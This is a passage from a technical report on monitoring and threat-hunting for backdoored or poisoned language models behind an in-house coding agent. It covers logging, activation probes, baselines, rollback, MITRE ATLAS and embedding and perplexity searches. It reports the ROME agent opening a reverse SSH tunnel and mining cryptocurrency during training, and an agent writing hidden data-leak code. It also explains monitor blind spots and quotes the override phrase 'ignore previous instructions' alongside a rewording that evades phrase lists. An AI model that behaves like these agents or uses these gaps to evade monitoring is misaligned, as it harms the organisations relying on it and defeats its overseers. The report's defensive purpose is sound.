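| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Which tool the agent used, and an identifier for the call | Yes, where available |
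| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The command itself and what it returned | No |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The system prompt, the request and the answer | No |

With the default settings, the record of a triggered step would show that the agent used the command line, but not which command it ran. A command that downloads an attacker's script would look the same as one that lists the files in a folder. The company has to turn on logging for at least the tool arguments before it can list commands and servers that appear for the first time.

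The model fields hold names, and two different files can have the same name, so the engineers add a custom field for the manifest's hash. Without it, they could not tell which steps a tampered copy of version 2 had handled.

These conventions may still change. Wang (2026), writing for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The company should record which version it follows, or later searches may use the wrong field names.

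### What a sample misses

Many operators log only a random sample of requests in detail. If the company logs 1 percent of its steps, it will record, on average, one of the week's 100 triggered steps. The chance that it records none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

| Share of steps logged | Triggered steps expected in the log each week | Chance that the log contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |
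| 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.003% |

If the pipeline logs 1 percent of steps, the chance that it records no triggered steps falls to about 2 percent over four weeks. But by then the log holds 400,000 steps, and someone still has to recognise the roughly four that were triggered.

The calculation also assumes that the software picks each step independently. Engineers often prefer to sample whole sessions, because a single step is hard to interpret without the steps before it. If a folder name is the trigger, all 100 triggered steps might come from five sessions. A 1 percent sample of sessions would then have a 95 percent chance of missing all five.

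When the software decides what to keep also matters, because at the end of a step it can use the anomaly score and the command as well as what it knew at the start, such as the model's name. A better plan for the company is to keep the fields that take little storage for every step, the full text of every step that a detector flags, and the full text of a random 1 percent of steps. The random sample lets the engineers check what the detector passes as normal. OpenTelemetry allows this plan, because a function that uploads full texts to separate storage should run whether or not the sampling rule keeps the span.

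### Reading activations in a serving engine

A *serving engine* is the software that runs a model for many users at once, and vLLM is a popular open-source one. Engineers can read activations in such an engine by attaching a *hook*, a small function that copies a chosen layer's output whenever that layer finishes. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that reads activations this way and passes them to probes.

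The main difficulty is *batching*. vLLM processes many requests together, so a layer's output is one table with a row for each token from every request in the batch. Suppose the engine has processed 100 tokens of request A's prompt and now takes the next four, while requests B and C are each producing one token. The table has six rows. The first four are A's 101st to 104th tokens, the fifth belongs to B and the sixth to C. On the next pass, C may have finished, and its row may belong to a new request. Khatri's library reads the engine's schedule on every pass to identify the request and token position for each row. A mistake in this mapping would attach one developer's anomaly score to another developer's request.

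A hook can also copy the wrong numbers. To save time, vLLM postpones an addition in Llama models from the end of one layer to the start of the next, so a simple hook gets only part of the layer's output. A probe trained with a research library, which does the addition immediately, would give meaningless scores on this partial output. To catch such errors, Khatri ran the same tiny models in both kinds of software and checked that the activations differed by no more than 0.1 percent.

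In another shortcut, engines often record a sequence of instructions for the graphics chip and replay it on each pass, without running the Python code that contains the hook. Khatri's library requires engineers to turn this feature off, which slows the engine. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe an IBM plug-in that includes the copying in the recorded sequence. They call the slowdown small but give no figure.

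### Blocking a step or only watching it

An *inline* probe runs before the model produces its next token and can stop the request. An *asynchronous* probe processes a queue of copied activations while the model keeps running. Khatri measured both with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. Eight inline probes, each a small neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7 percent of the time the model needed. The same delay would be about 13 percent on a graphics chip that produces a token every 10 milliseconds, though Khatri makes no claim about the delay on such chips.

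In vLLM, a stopped request will usually still produce at least one more token, because the engine finishes scheduling a pass before it checks for cancelled requests. The extra token matters little for a coding agent, because a command does nothing until the surrounding program runs it. The company can therefore use an asynchronous probe and have the program wait for its score before running anything. Ko and colleagues give an example of a probe in a similar position, which scores each step for signs that the agent is about to follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a tool's output.

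The company must also decide what happens when a score does not arrive in time. The program can run the command anyway (*failing open*) or refuse it (*failing closed*). Failing closed is safer for commands that use the internet, but a slow probe could then stop all the developers' work.

Queues have a similar problem when a probe is slower than the model. Khatri attached a probe deliberately made to take about twice as long per token as the model. With a short queue, the software dropped about half of the activations. When Khatri set the software to drop none, the model slowed to the probe's pace and produced 53 percent fewer tokens per second. If the company's system drops half its readings without counting the losses, 50 of the 100 weekly triggered steps get no score, and in the records they look like steps that passed.

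### How caching and quantisation change the readings

An agent resends the session history at each step. With *prefix caching*, the inference engine reuses its stored calculations for tokens it has already processed, so an ordinary hook gets no activations for them. If 9,500 of a prompt's 10,000 tokens are cached, an average over the prompt's activations covers only the last 500 tokens. If the cache is empty the next day, the average covers all 10,000, and the anomaly score changes even though the prompt has not. Scoring only the last token of the prompt avoids this, because the engine always computes that token.

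vLLM also has a built-in feature for extracting activations. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it manages them in the same way as the cache, so it can work with cached prompts. Its purpose is to collect training data for small models that speed up large ones. It saves activations for the prompt but not for the answer, and the first version makes the engine wait while it writes them to disk.

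Quantisation changes the activations. Suppose it shifts each of a layer's 4,096 numbers by a tenth of its normal standard deviation. No single number would look unusual, but the squared Mahalanobis distance would rise by 4,096 × 0.01, or about 41. That is nearly half the standard deviation of 90 in the earlier example with independent numbers. A threshold that used to flag 1 percent of harmless steps would flag about 3 percent. Engineers therefore need to record the baseline with the quantised model, in the same engine that will serve it. Even then, the same prompt can produce slightly different activations in a large batch and a small one, because the chip may add numbers in a different order.

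Engineers can also quantise the saved activations from two bytes a number to one, which halves their size but may erase small differences that a detector needs. If the largest number in an activation is 100, a scale with 255 evenly spaced values from −100 to 100 has steps of about 0.8, so every number between −0.39 and 0.39 becomes zero. This matters for detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives great weight to small deviations in numbers that normally vary little.

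### Storage per token

The space that activations take up is

tokens × layers × width × bytes per number.

One layer with a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number takes 8,192 bytes per token. Schmitt-Ulms gives the example of a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and four layers, which comes to 268 megabytes. If each of the company's ten million weekly steps has 5,000 tokens, its choices are roughly these:

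| What the company keeps | Per step | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| One anomaly score | 4 bytes | 40 megabytes |
| The text, at four bytes a token | 20 kilobytes | 200 gigabytes |
| Activations of the last prompt token, one layer | 8 kilobytes | 82 gigabytes |
| Activations of the last prompt token, 32 layers | 262 kilobytes | 2.6 terabytes |
| Activations of every token, one layer | 41 megabytes | 410 terabytes |
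| Activations of every token, 32 layers | 1.3 gigabytes | 13 petabytes |

The text takes little space to store. Engineers can rerun a step from the text, the settings and the exact model version, and recover its activations almost exactly. So the company doesn't need to keep raw activations for most steps, but it must keep version 2's files after retiring that version. Rerunning steps is less useful when the company has to delete the text.

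### Recording the baseline

Before version 2 serves anyone, the engineers run it on trusted inputs. They store its answers to the canary prompts, the mean and covariance of its activations, the anomaly scores they will use to set thresholds, and how often it uses each tool. These records take little space, since the covariance matrix for one layer needs 67 megabytes at four bytes per number.

If version 2 already has a backdoor at this point, hashes, canary prompts and drift statistics will treat it as normal.

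Activation detectors can still work, as several did on Keenan and colleagues' backdoored models, provided that the trusted inputs rarely contain the trigger. If the trigger is a folder name that appears in many of the company's projects, the engineers may record it hundreds of times and train the detector to classify it as normal. They can reduce this risk by taking some trusted inputs from outside the company, such as public programming tasks, but a detector fitted only to those would raise more false alarms on the company's own work.

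### Shadow running and a small release

Version 2 first runs in shadow mode, as Anthropic's jailbreak detectors did. The serving software sends it copies of live requests and records its answers, while developers still get answers from version 1. Version 2 must not carry out its own commands, so at each step the software gives it version 1's history so far and records what version 2 would have done next.

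If the company copies 10 percent of steps for a week, version 2 gets a million of them, about ten of which contain the trigger. The payload does no harm here, and the engineers can compare both versions on identical inputs. If the versions choose different kinds of action on 3 percent of the steps, that leaves 30,000 differences, too many to read, but the engineers can start with the few in which version 2 tries to contact a server that version 1 has never used. They can also change the date in some of the copies to look for a trigger that would otherwise first appear next year. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that both versions share, perhaps because they come from the same base model.

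The company then lets version 2 answer 1 percent of real requests. If error rates, refusals and response times stay close to those of version 1, the company raises the share in stages. This is a good way to find common faults, but in a week at 1 percent, version 2 handles only 100,000 steps. As with the 1 percent log, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the trigger. Passing this stage is therefore very weak evidence that version 2 has no backdoor.

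### From an alert to a rollback

Some weeks after full release, a detector flags an attempt by version 2 to download a script from an unknown server. The program holds the command and sends an alert with the trace's identifier, the manifest's hash, the anomaly score and the command.

The engineer on duty first preserves the evidence by exempting the session from automatic deletion and copying the files in service. If their hashes do not match the manifest, someone has swapped a file. If they match, the engineer replays the step on an isolated machine, with version 2 and with a model from a different maker. If version 2 repeatedly generates the request for the script and the other model never does, the engineer can remove parts of the prompt to find which part causes it. Searching older records for similar steps is called a threat hunt.

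Until the cause is clear, the company can block the agent's internet access, which is less disruptive than withdrawing the agent and easy to reverse. If the evidence supports the suspicion, the company rolls back to version 1. A *rollback* has to restore the whole manifest, including the template and system prompt, along with version 1's baseline and thresholds. With version 2's thresholds, the detector might flag nearly everything version 1 does, or almost nothing.

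A rollback doesn't undo commands that have already run, so the company must also replace any passwords the agent could reach. A rollback also doesn't help if version 1 has the same backdoor, so the company should keep a model from an unrelated source ready, even if it is weaker.

### Retraining and the moving baseline

Suppose nobody notices the backdoor, and three months after release the company fine-tunes version 2 on recent sessions to make version 3. Those sessions include about 1,300 triggered steps, many with the payload. Training on these steps could strengthen the backdoor, or pass it on to a clean model if the company trains a replacement on the same records. The company should leave out every step a detector has flagged. It should also keep a list of the records it uses for each version, so it can find the affected versions if it discovers the trigger later.

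Retraining changes a model's ordinary answers, so a retrained model will set off many of the alarms based on the previous version. Recording a new baseline can stop these alarms, but if someone tampered with the model during retraining, the new baseline will include the tampered behaviour as normal.

Frequent refreshes can also hide a slow change. Suppose the share of steps that use the internet rises by one percentage point at each of ten retrainings, from 5 to 15 percent. The population stability index between consecutive versions never exceeds 0.002, but the index between the first and last versions is 0.12, which is above the lowest usual alarm level. The company should therefore keep its first baseline permanently and compare each new version with both the first and the previous one.

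Retraining can change what an activation value represents, so an old average may no longer apply. Engineers can compute a fresh baseline by running each new version of the model on the same trusted inputs, which avoids new traffic that might contain a backdoor trigger. A second person should approve any additions to these inputs, as with a change to the model.

### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

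The company may also buy or download new training data. Engineers can test this data by fine-tuning a copy of the model on it alone and checking the copy's behavior. However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that data can pass such a test and still create a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

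Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the model can link the German trait to either. It tends to link the trait to the task, and the trait then does not appear in conversations about other subjects. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the name.

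The effect also appeared with other kinds of data, including one harmful case. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, each with a system prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7 percent of the time when they mixed in clean examples and 6.7 percent when they did not. The rate did not change under an ordinary system prompt.

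These results come from fine-tuning language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and from a small image classifier. The poisoned examples made up a noticeable part of the training data, about 5 percent in the main experiment. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, which is likely when a company adds new coding sessions to its own. The engineers therefore have to test version 3 itself, after training it on the complete mixture. Even then, they will see the behaviour only if their test prompts contain the trigger.

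### Who can see what

The hypothetical company can make all these checks because it hosts the model. Customers who rent access and the model's developer have different records:

| | Customer who rents access | Company that hosts an open-weight model | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and outputs | Its own | All of its own | Only those that pass through its own service |
| Commands and connections | Yes, if its own software runs the agent | Yes | Usually not, if customers run the agent |
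| Activations, weights and hashes | No | Yes | Yes, for the copies it runs |
| Original training data and checkpoints | No | Usually not | Yes |

The customer can still send canary prompts, measure drift and watch for new commands.

Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The developer of an open-weight model has such data but cannot see the company's live traffic, where the trigger appears. Rao and colleagues also say these groups share little information because companies protect trade secrets, fear legal trouble and have promised their customers privacy.

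### What practitioners find difficult

Rao and colleagues' report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is a survey of problems in monitoring and does not test any method. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 with people from government, companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the statements they had collected into six categories:

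- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people and the system interact
- security: attacks and misuse
- compliance: laws, standards and policies
- large-scale impacts: wider effects on people

Several of the problems would affect the company's plans for version 2. Under functionality, participants asked how to set baselines and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Drift was hard to detect, and correct answers for comparison were often late, expensive or unavailable. Under operations, the main barrier was logs scattered across many machines. Participants also said that organisations underuse the telemetry they have. One participant was unsure what anyone plans to do once a monitor reports an anomaly.

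The only barrier the report lists specifically under security is detecting deceptive behaviour, such as a system that behaves differently when someone is watching. The report's evidence is published papers and near-verbatim notes of what participants said. This evidence shows what experts worry about, but not how often monitoring fails or which problem does the most damage.

### Privacy limits on keeping prompts

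OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and answers out of traces by default, partly because they may contain sensitive information, such as customers' names. For live systems that need this content, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace. An engineer investigating slow responses can then read the timings without seeing anyone's prompts.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Security can be a legitimate reason to keep logs, but it does not justify keeping everything indefinitely. If the company deletes the text after 30 days, it will have about 430 triggered steps at any time, more than enough to confirm a backdoor once it knows the trigger. But it cannot read what the agent did in earlier months, so it may not know which passwords were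 exposed.

A compromise is to delete the text after 30 days and keep the model version, anomaly score, tool name and network address for a year. These fields reveal much less than the text, but they are not anonymous. Rao and colleagues point out that times and details of activity can help identify a user even when a record doesn't include their name.

Replacing the text with activations does not solve the problem either because, as Khatri notes, activations and probe results also come from what users write. A probe could even infer something a developer never stated, such as an illness. The documentation for Khatri's library discourages using probes this way and advises operators to tell people what they monitor. The library's logs record an activation's shape but not its values.

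### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets minimum record-keeping requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include AI for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. An in-house coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that uses the same model to rank job applicants would.

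In the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws specify otherwise. Under Article 72, providers must also have a plan for *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Article 15 is more directly relevant to backdoors, since it requires measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained models where appropriate. None of these articles requires anyone to record activations.

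*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed many of these duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says that the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The logging duties will apply from the same dates.

The date for post-market monitoring is less clear. European Parliament Research says all the rules for high-risk AI will apply by August 2028. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, says the monitoring and incident-reporting duties have applied to providers of AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. A manufacturer of such products would be unwise to rely on the later date without legal advice.

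Technical standards that would help companies comply are also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the quality management standard out of those planned for high-risk systems.

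## Threat hunting in AI systems

The checks described so far run automatically and raise an alarm when a number crosses a threshold. In *threat hunting*, an analyst starts by assuming that an attacker has already succeeded, works out what traces the attack would leave, and searches the records for them even though no alarm has gone off. The practice comes from network security, where an intruder who avoids the known alarms can stay inside a company's systems for months. Hunters there examine network ports, traffic patterns and system activity, according to *From Packets to Intent*, the abstract of a 2026 TROOPERS conference talk on threat hunting in AI systems.

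### Alerting, red-teaming and incident response

Alerting software compares events with patterns that someone wrote in advance. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reproduces a security ticket from July 2026, triggered when a machine contacted an address made of four common words joined by hyphens. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives out such addresses for tunnels that let people reach internal machines from outside. Most uses are harmless, but at least one hacking group controls its victims' machines this way. The ticket's writers could not tell whether this use was harmless, so they asked the organisation to check. An attack through a different kind of address would not have matched the pattern.

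In red-teaming, staff or hired testers simulate attacks. A red team might try to plant a backdoor in the company's coding agent, while a threat hunter looks for one that somebody else has planted.

Incident response begins once an organisation knows it has a problem. In one exercise from *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do this work, the agent gets a snapshot of a compromised machine and two alerts about a reverse shell (a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the machine) and its outbound traffic. The agent has to work out that the attacker got in through an unprotected database. It also has to find a login key and a scheduled job that the attacker left behind, neither of which raised an alert, and write a cleanup plan.

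The two activities often overlap. Microsoft's security staff investigated a few malicious code repositories that were disguised as technical assessments for job applicants and had led to known break-ins. They identified naming and coding patterns that the repositories shared, then searched public code-hosting sites for the same patterns.

### The steps of a hunt

A hunt needs a *hypothesis* specific enough to be disproved. For example, a hunter can use logs to check whether the agent has run downloads that its tasks did not call for, but logs can't settle a claim as vague as "the model may have a backdoor". The hunter writes down which records would confirm the hypothesis and which would refute it, then checks that the company has them. If the company hasn't been logging tool arguments, the hunt can't continue until it starts.

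A *query* then reduces millions of records to a list short enough to read. In *triage*, the hunter sorts the list into cases with an innocent explanation, suspicious cases and cases that need more data. Finally, the hunter turns the query into a permanent detection, a rule that runs on every new record and can be useful even if the hunt found nothing.

Hunting can help with rare triggers because a query can combine several conditions that are each too common to justify an alarm. Suppose one harmless step in 50 uses the internet, one in 100 of those contacts a new address, and one in 100 of those runs what it downloads. Only 20 harmless steps among the company's ten million a week would meet all three conditions, few enough to read alongside 100 triggered ones. But the query misses any backdoor whose steps don't meet all three conditions.

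### MITRE ATLAS

Hunters take many of their hypotheses from catalogues of known attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATT&CK for ordinary computer networks and ATLAS for AI systems. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS* explains that both separate *tactics*, the attacker's objectives, from *techniques*, the methods. The two catalogues increasingly overlap. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among that catalogue's October additions.

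The July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics. Four of its entries are especially relevant to a company that downloads models:

| Entry | What the attacker does | Maturity | A hypothesis for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning | Adds, removes or alters training examples | Realized | A dataset the company bought links some phrase to a command |
| AML.T0018.000, Poison AI Model | Changes the weights, by training or directly | Demonstrated | Version 2 runs commands that version 1 never ran on similar tasks |
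| AML.T0018.002, Embed Malware | Puts malicious code in the model file | Realized | Loading the file started another program |
| AML.T0018.003, Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Changes the template or built-in instructions | Demonstrated | The template contains an instruction nobody approved |

MITRE added the last of these on 31 July 2026. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced the maturity labels, which grade the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" that attackers have used it. The labels help a hunter set priorities, but they can only reflect attacks that someone noticed, and a successful backdoor is hard to notice. The "realized" label on data poisoning also covers cruder attacks, such as making a model generally worse, so it is not evidence that anyone has used poisoned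 data to plant a backdoor in a working product.

ATLAS's countermeasure on telemetry, AML.M0024, recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. The logs also need protection, because ATLAS's entry on stealing AI artefacts, AML.T0035, lists telemetry among the things attackers collect. An attacker who can read the logs may find passwords in them and learn which steps the company's detectors flag.

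The ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now publishes new editions monthly. A small team has to choose among so many entries. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes one way to do so, in which MITRE's analysts mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely.

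For a coding agent, contact with an outside server is a plausible chokepoint, because an attacker needs it to deliver a script, receive stolen passwords or control the machine remotely.

### A hunt on the coding agent

The hypothetical company therefore starts with the hypothesis that some input makes the agent contact a destination no task needs. The hunt covers the past 30 days, about 43 million steps, for which the company still has the full text. The analyst joins four sets of records:

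| Records | What they contribute |
|---|---|
| Firewall log | Time, machine and destination of each connection |
| Process records | The program that opened the connection and the command that started it |
| Agent traces | The tool call containing that command, the session and the manifest hash of the model version |
| Stored text | Everything the model had read before it issued the command |

The analyst needs the process records because one command, such as installing a package, can start a dozen programs that each contact several servers. The analyst traces each connection in the firewall log back to the text and keeps any that match no step. Such a connection may come from a job that an earlier command scheduled to run overnight.

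Suppose the agents contacted 20,000 different addresses. Removing those on the company's approved list, such as public package registries, leaves 3,000. The analyst then checks whether each address appeared in anything the model had read, including the request, the project's files and any web pages. If it did, the agent may have been doing its task, or it may have been obeying an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page, which calls for a separate hunt. An address that comes from a backdoor in the weights can appear first in the model's own output. Setting aside the addresses the model had read leaves 140, which take about 12 hours to review at five minutes each.

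Most of the 140 turn out to be servers that installation programs contact on their own, or addresses the model made up. One is harder to explain, because 390 steps downloaded a script from it. The analyst groups those steps by model version:

| Model version | Steps in 30 days | Steps that contacted the address | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 4 million | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 39 million | 390 | 10 |

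At version 2's rate, version 1 should have contacted the address about 40 times. If the steps were independent, zero contacts would be overwhelming evidence that the versions differ. But if triggered steps come in sessions of 20, those 40 steps amount to two sessions, and version 1 could have missed both by chance about 14 percent of the time. The two versions may also have served different teams, so the analyst should compare them within the same projects.

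The next task is to find what the 390 inputs have in common. Features that are common everywhere can mislead, so the analyst compares the flagged steps with steps of the same kind, from the same weeks, that did not contact the address:

| Feature of the input | Flagged steps | Comparison steps |
|---|---|---|
| Python project | 81% | 78% |
| Request to install a package | 34% | 30% |
| A folder named "billing-eu" in a file path | 100% | 0.3% |

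With thousands of features to compare, some will differ by chance, so the analyst can look for candidates in half the sessions and check them in the other half. A feature that passes may still only accompany the real trigger, for example if one team uses both the folder name and an unusual file header. To separate them, the analyst replays some steps, changing one feature at a time.

Before starting, the company should decide which results would end the hunt. If renaming the folder stops version 2's downloads, and version 1 never downloads the script from the same inputs, these results confirm the hypothesis and incident response begins. If the analyst finds an innocent explanation for every remaining destination and every unmatched connection, the hunt ends without a finding. Missing logs would leave the hunt inconclusive.

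If the search found no triggered steps among 43 million, the company could be 95 percent confident that the trigger rate was below about one in 14 million. This assumes that triggered steps are independent and that each causes a connection the search would recognise. Triggered steps tend to cluster, so the true upper limit is higher. A backdoor set to trigger next year would also have left no record for the search to find.

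The query can now become a permanent rule that flags any destination that is neither approved nor in the text the model had read. It would raise about 140 alerts a month, or about five a day. That number would fall as the analyst approved more destinations, but an attacker could use any approved destination without triggering the rule.

### Splunk's search of chat templates

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a threat hunt carried out for Splunk, which sells software for searching logs. The hunt searched model files instead of activity logs. GGUF, a popular file format for running models on one's own machine, can store a chat template alongside the weights. The template formats each conversation, and an attacker can hide an instruction in it, as Su and colleagues did. The hunt tested the hypothesis that someone had already done this in a published model.

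In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. Many files are several gigabytes, but the template is near the beginning, so the software downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes. An early version took up to two minutes per repository, and a rewritten one took about ten seconds. If each model had its own repository and the software processed one at a time, the rewrite would cut the search from about seven months to 18 days.

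Removing duplicates reduced the metadata from roughly 156,000 files to about 1,200 distinct records, and further comparison left about 50 templates worth reading. Hodgkinson looked especially for differences between the template in a file and the one on the model's public page, because a user who read only the page would miss an instruction that appeared only in the file. The differences concerned style or the software the model was meant to run on. The templates for tool use were also harmless and gave instructions such as which data format to use. Hodgkinson concludes that poisoned templates are a plausible risk that attackers are not currently exploiting.

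That is good evidence about the files searched, since the search covered a very large public collection and ended with a person reading the unusual templates. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general, because someone targeting a single company could send it a file privately or upload one after January. A clean template also doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights. A company can repeat the search on its own registry with little effort, and it should look for instructions that appear in both copies of a template as well as for mismatches.

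### What a hijacked coding agent does to a machine

When the payload is a command, the operating system can record its effects, because the attacker's code needs a process to run in and usually has to open files or connections to do anything useful. The coding-agent research by Minnich and colleagues, a joint project of Microsoft's Defender researchers and its AI red team, concerns such payloads.

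Programs do these things through *system calls*, their requests to the operating system. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) lists ordered sequences of calls that identify malicious behaviour. It was written for model files that contain malicious code, but an agent's commands would produce the same sequences:

| Payload | Sequence of system calls, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | Open a sensitive file, read it, connect to another machine, send data |
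| Reverse shell | Connect to another machine, attach input, output and error messages to that connection, start a command line |
| Crypto-mining | Start the mining program, connect to a port that mining services use, send data |
| Adding a login key | Open the list of authorised keys for writing, write to it |

The order matters because a coding agent reads files and opens connections all day. Some ordinary work also matches these sequences. For example, a cloud provider's command-line tool reads a credentials file, connects to the provider and sends data, so the analyst must check the destination to distinguish this from theft. The firewall-based hunt would miss the addition of a login key, which needs no outgoing connection, but a search of file records could find it.

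### The ROME incident

The best-documented case of network records exposing an AI agent's unwanted behaviour comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME. The case involved no planted backdoor. An Alibaba-backed team was training ROME with reinforcement learning, letting it call tools and run code on cloud machines, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like crypto-mining.

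The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular times across several training runs, and the team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs contained the commands that had caused it. None of the tasks had asked for mining or access to other networks.

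In one case, the agent opened a *reverse SSH tunnel* to an outside address. In such a tunnel, a machine inside the network connects to a computer outside, which can then send commands back through that connection. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't prevent this. The agent also used the team's graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency.

Alerts prompted the investigation, so it was not strictly a hunt, but the decisive step was again to match network records with agent traces. The team later gathered logs from the whole dataset, sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories and built training examples to discourage it.

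The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and describes no attacker or trigger. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) uses "backdoor" to mean the tunnel out of the closed system. The incident offers only limited reassurance about detecting trained backdoors, because firewalls already look for crypto-mining and the agent did it repeatedly. An attacker could design a payload that makes one short connection to an ordinary-looking address.

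### Searching text with embeddings and perplexity

Hunters can also search the prompts themselves, most simply with a list of phrases. A query on the *Microsoft 365 Copilot* page of KQL Search, a query-sharing site, looks for attempts to plant lasting instructions in an AI assistant's memory. It combines phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" with a search for changes made by people other than the memory's owner. Microsoft has also given its Defender security product searches for prompt-injection attempts, which try to override an assistant's instructions. A phrase list is easy to understand, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the instruction, for example as "disregard what you were told earlier".

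Embeddings can find such rewordings. The software computes embeddings of a known attack and of every stored prompt, then ranks the prompts by *cosine similarity*,

a·b / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are two embeddings and |a| and |b| are their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The hunter reads the highest-ranked prompts first. Without a known attack to start from, the hunter can group prompts by similarity and read a few from each small, unfamiliar group.

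Perplexity helps find text that is strange in itself. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N under a language model, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A prompt in which every token has a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. If three of its 5,000 tokens are replaced by a backdoor trigger whose tokens each have a probability of one in a million, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises only to 4.03, but that of a ten-token window containing the trigger rises to about 167. Threat hunters therefore have to score short windows. In a coding agent's traffic, many of the highest scores will come from harmless random-looking text, such as file hashes and access keys.

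The TROOPERS talk proposes these methods for finding prompt injection, abuse of an agent's abilities and attempts to extract sensitive information. The abstract gives no detection rates. In all three cases, the attacker writes at least part of the text, so the text may show malicious intent. A backdoor trigger such as "billing-eu", however, has neither a suspicious meaning nor high perplexity.

Embeddings are more useful later in a backdoor hunt, once the analyst has flagged steps from another source. If the trigger is a topic or a tone, the inputs to those steps may have no word in common, but their embeddings may still cluster.

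### Payloads that leave no network or process record

Some payloads consist entirely of what the model writes. Hodgkinson describes a template that tells a model to include the default password "hunter2" whenever someone asks for a login system. The agent saves a file, as it does on thousands of other steps, and contacts nobody. The insecure code in the Sleeper Agents experiment and the kernel flaws in AISLE's experiment are the same kind of payload.

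The damage may show up in logs later, on a different system. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a coding agent that had modified itself to do well on a poisoned benchmark wrote code with a hidden path for leaking data in 12 of 30 new tasks. A network connection would appear only when somebody ran the finished program, perhaps months later on a customer's server. Tracing it back would require knowing which agent step wrote which lines of code.

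Other payloads use the network but contact only familiar destinations. ATLAS describes a fake connector that let AI agents send email through Postmark, an email service. Its publisher waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, then released a version that secretly copied every email to the attacker. Although the connector was malicious software, a backdoored model with access to email could do the same. The firewall would record connections to the usual email service, so investigators would need a list of recipients to find the extra address.

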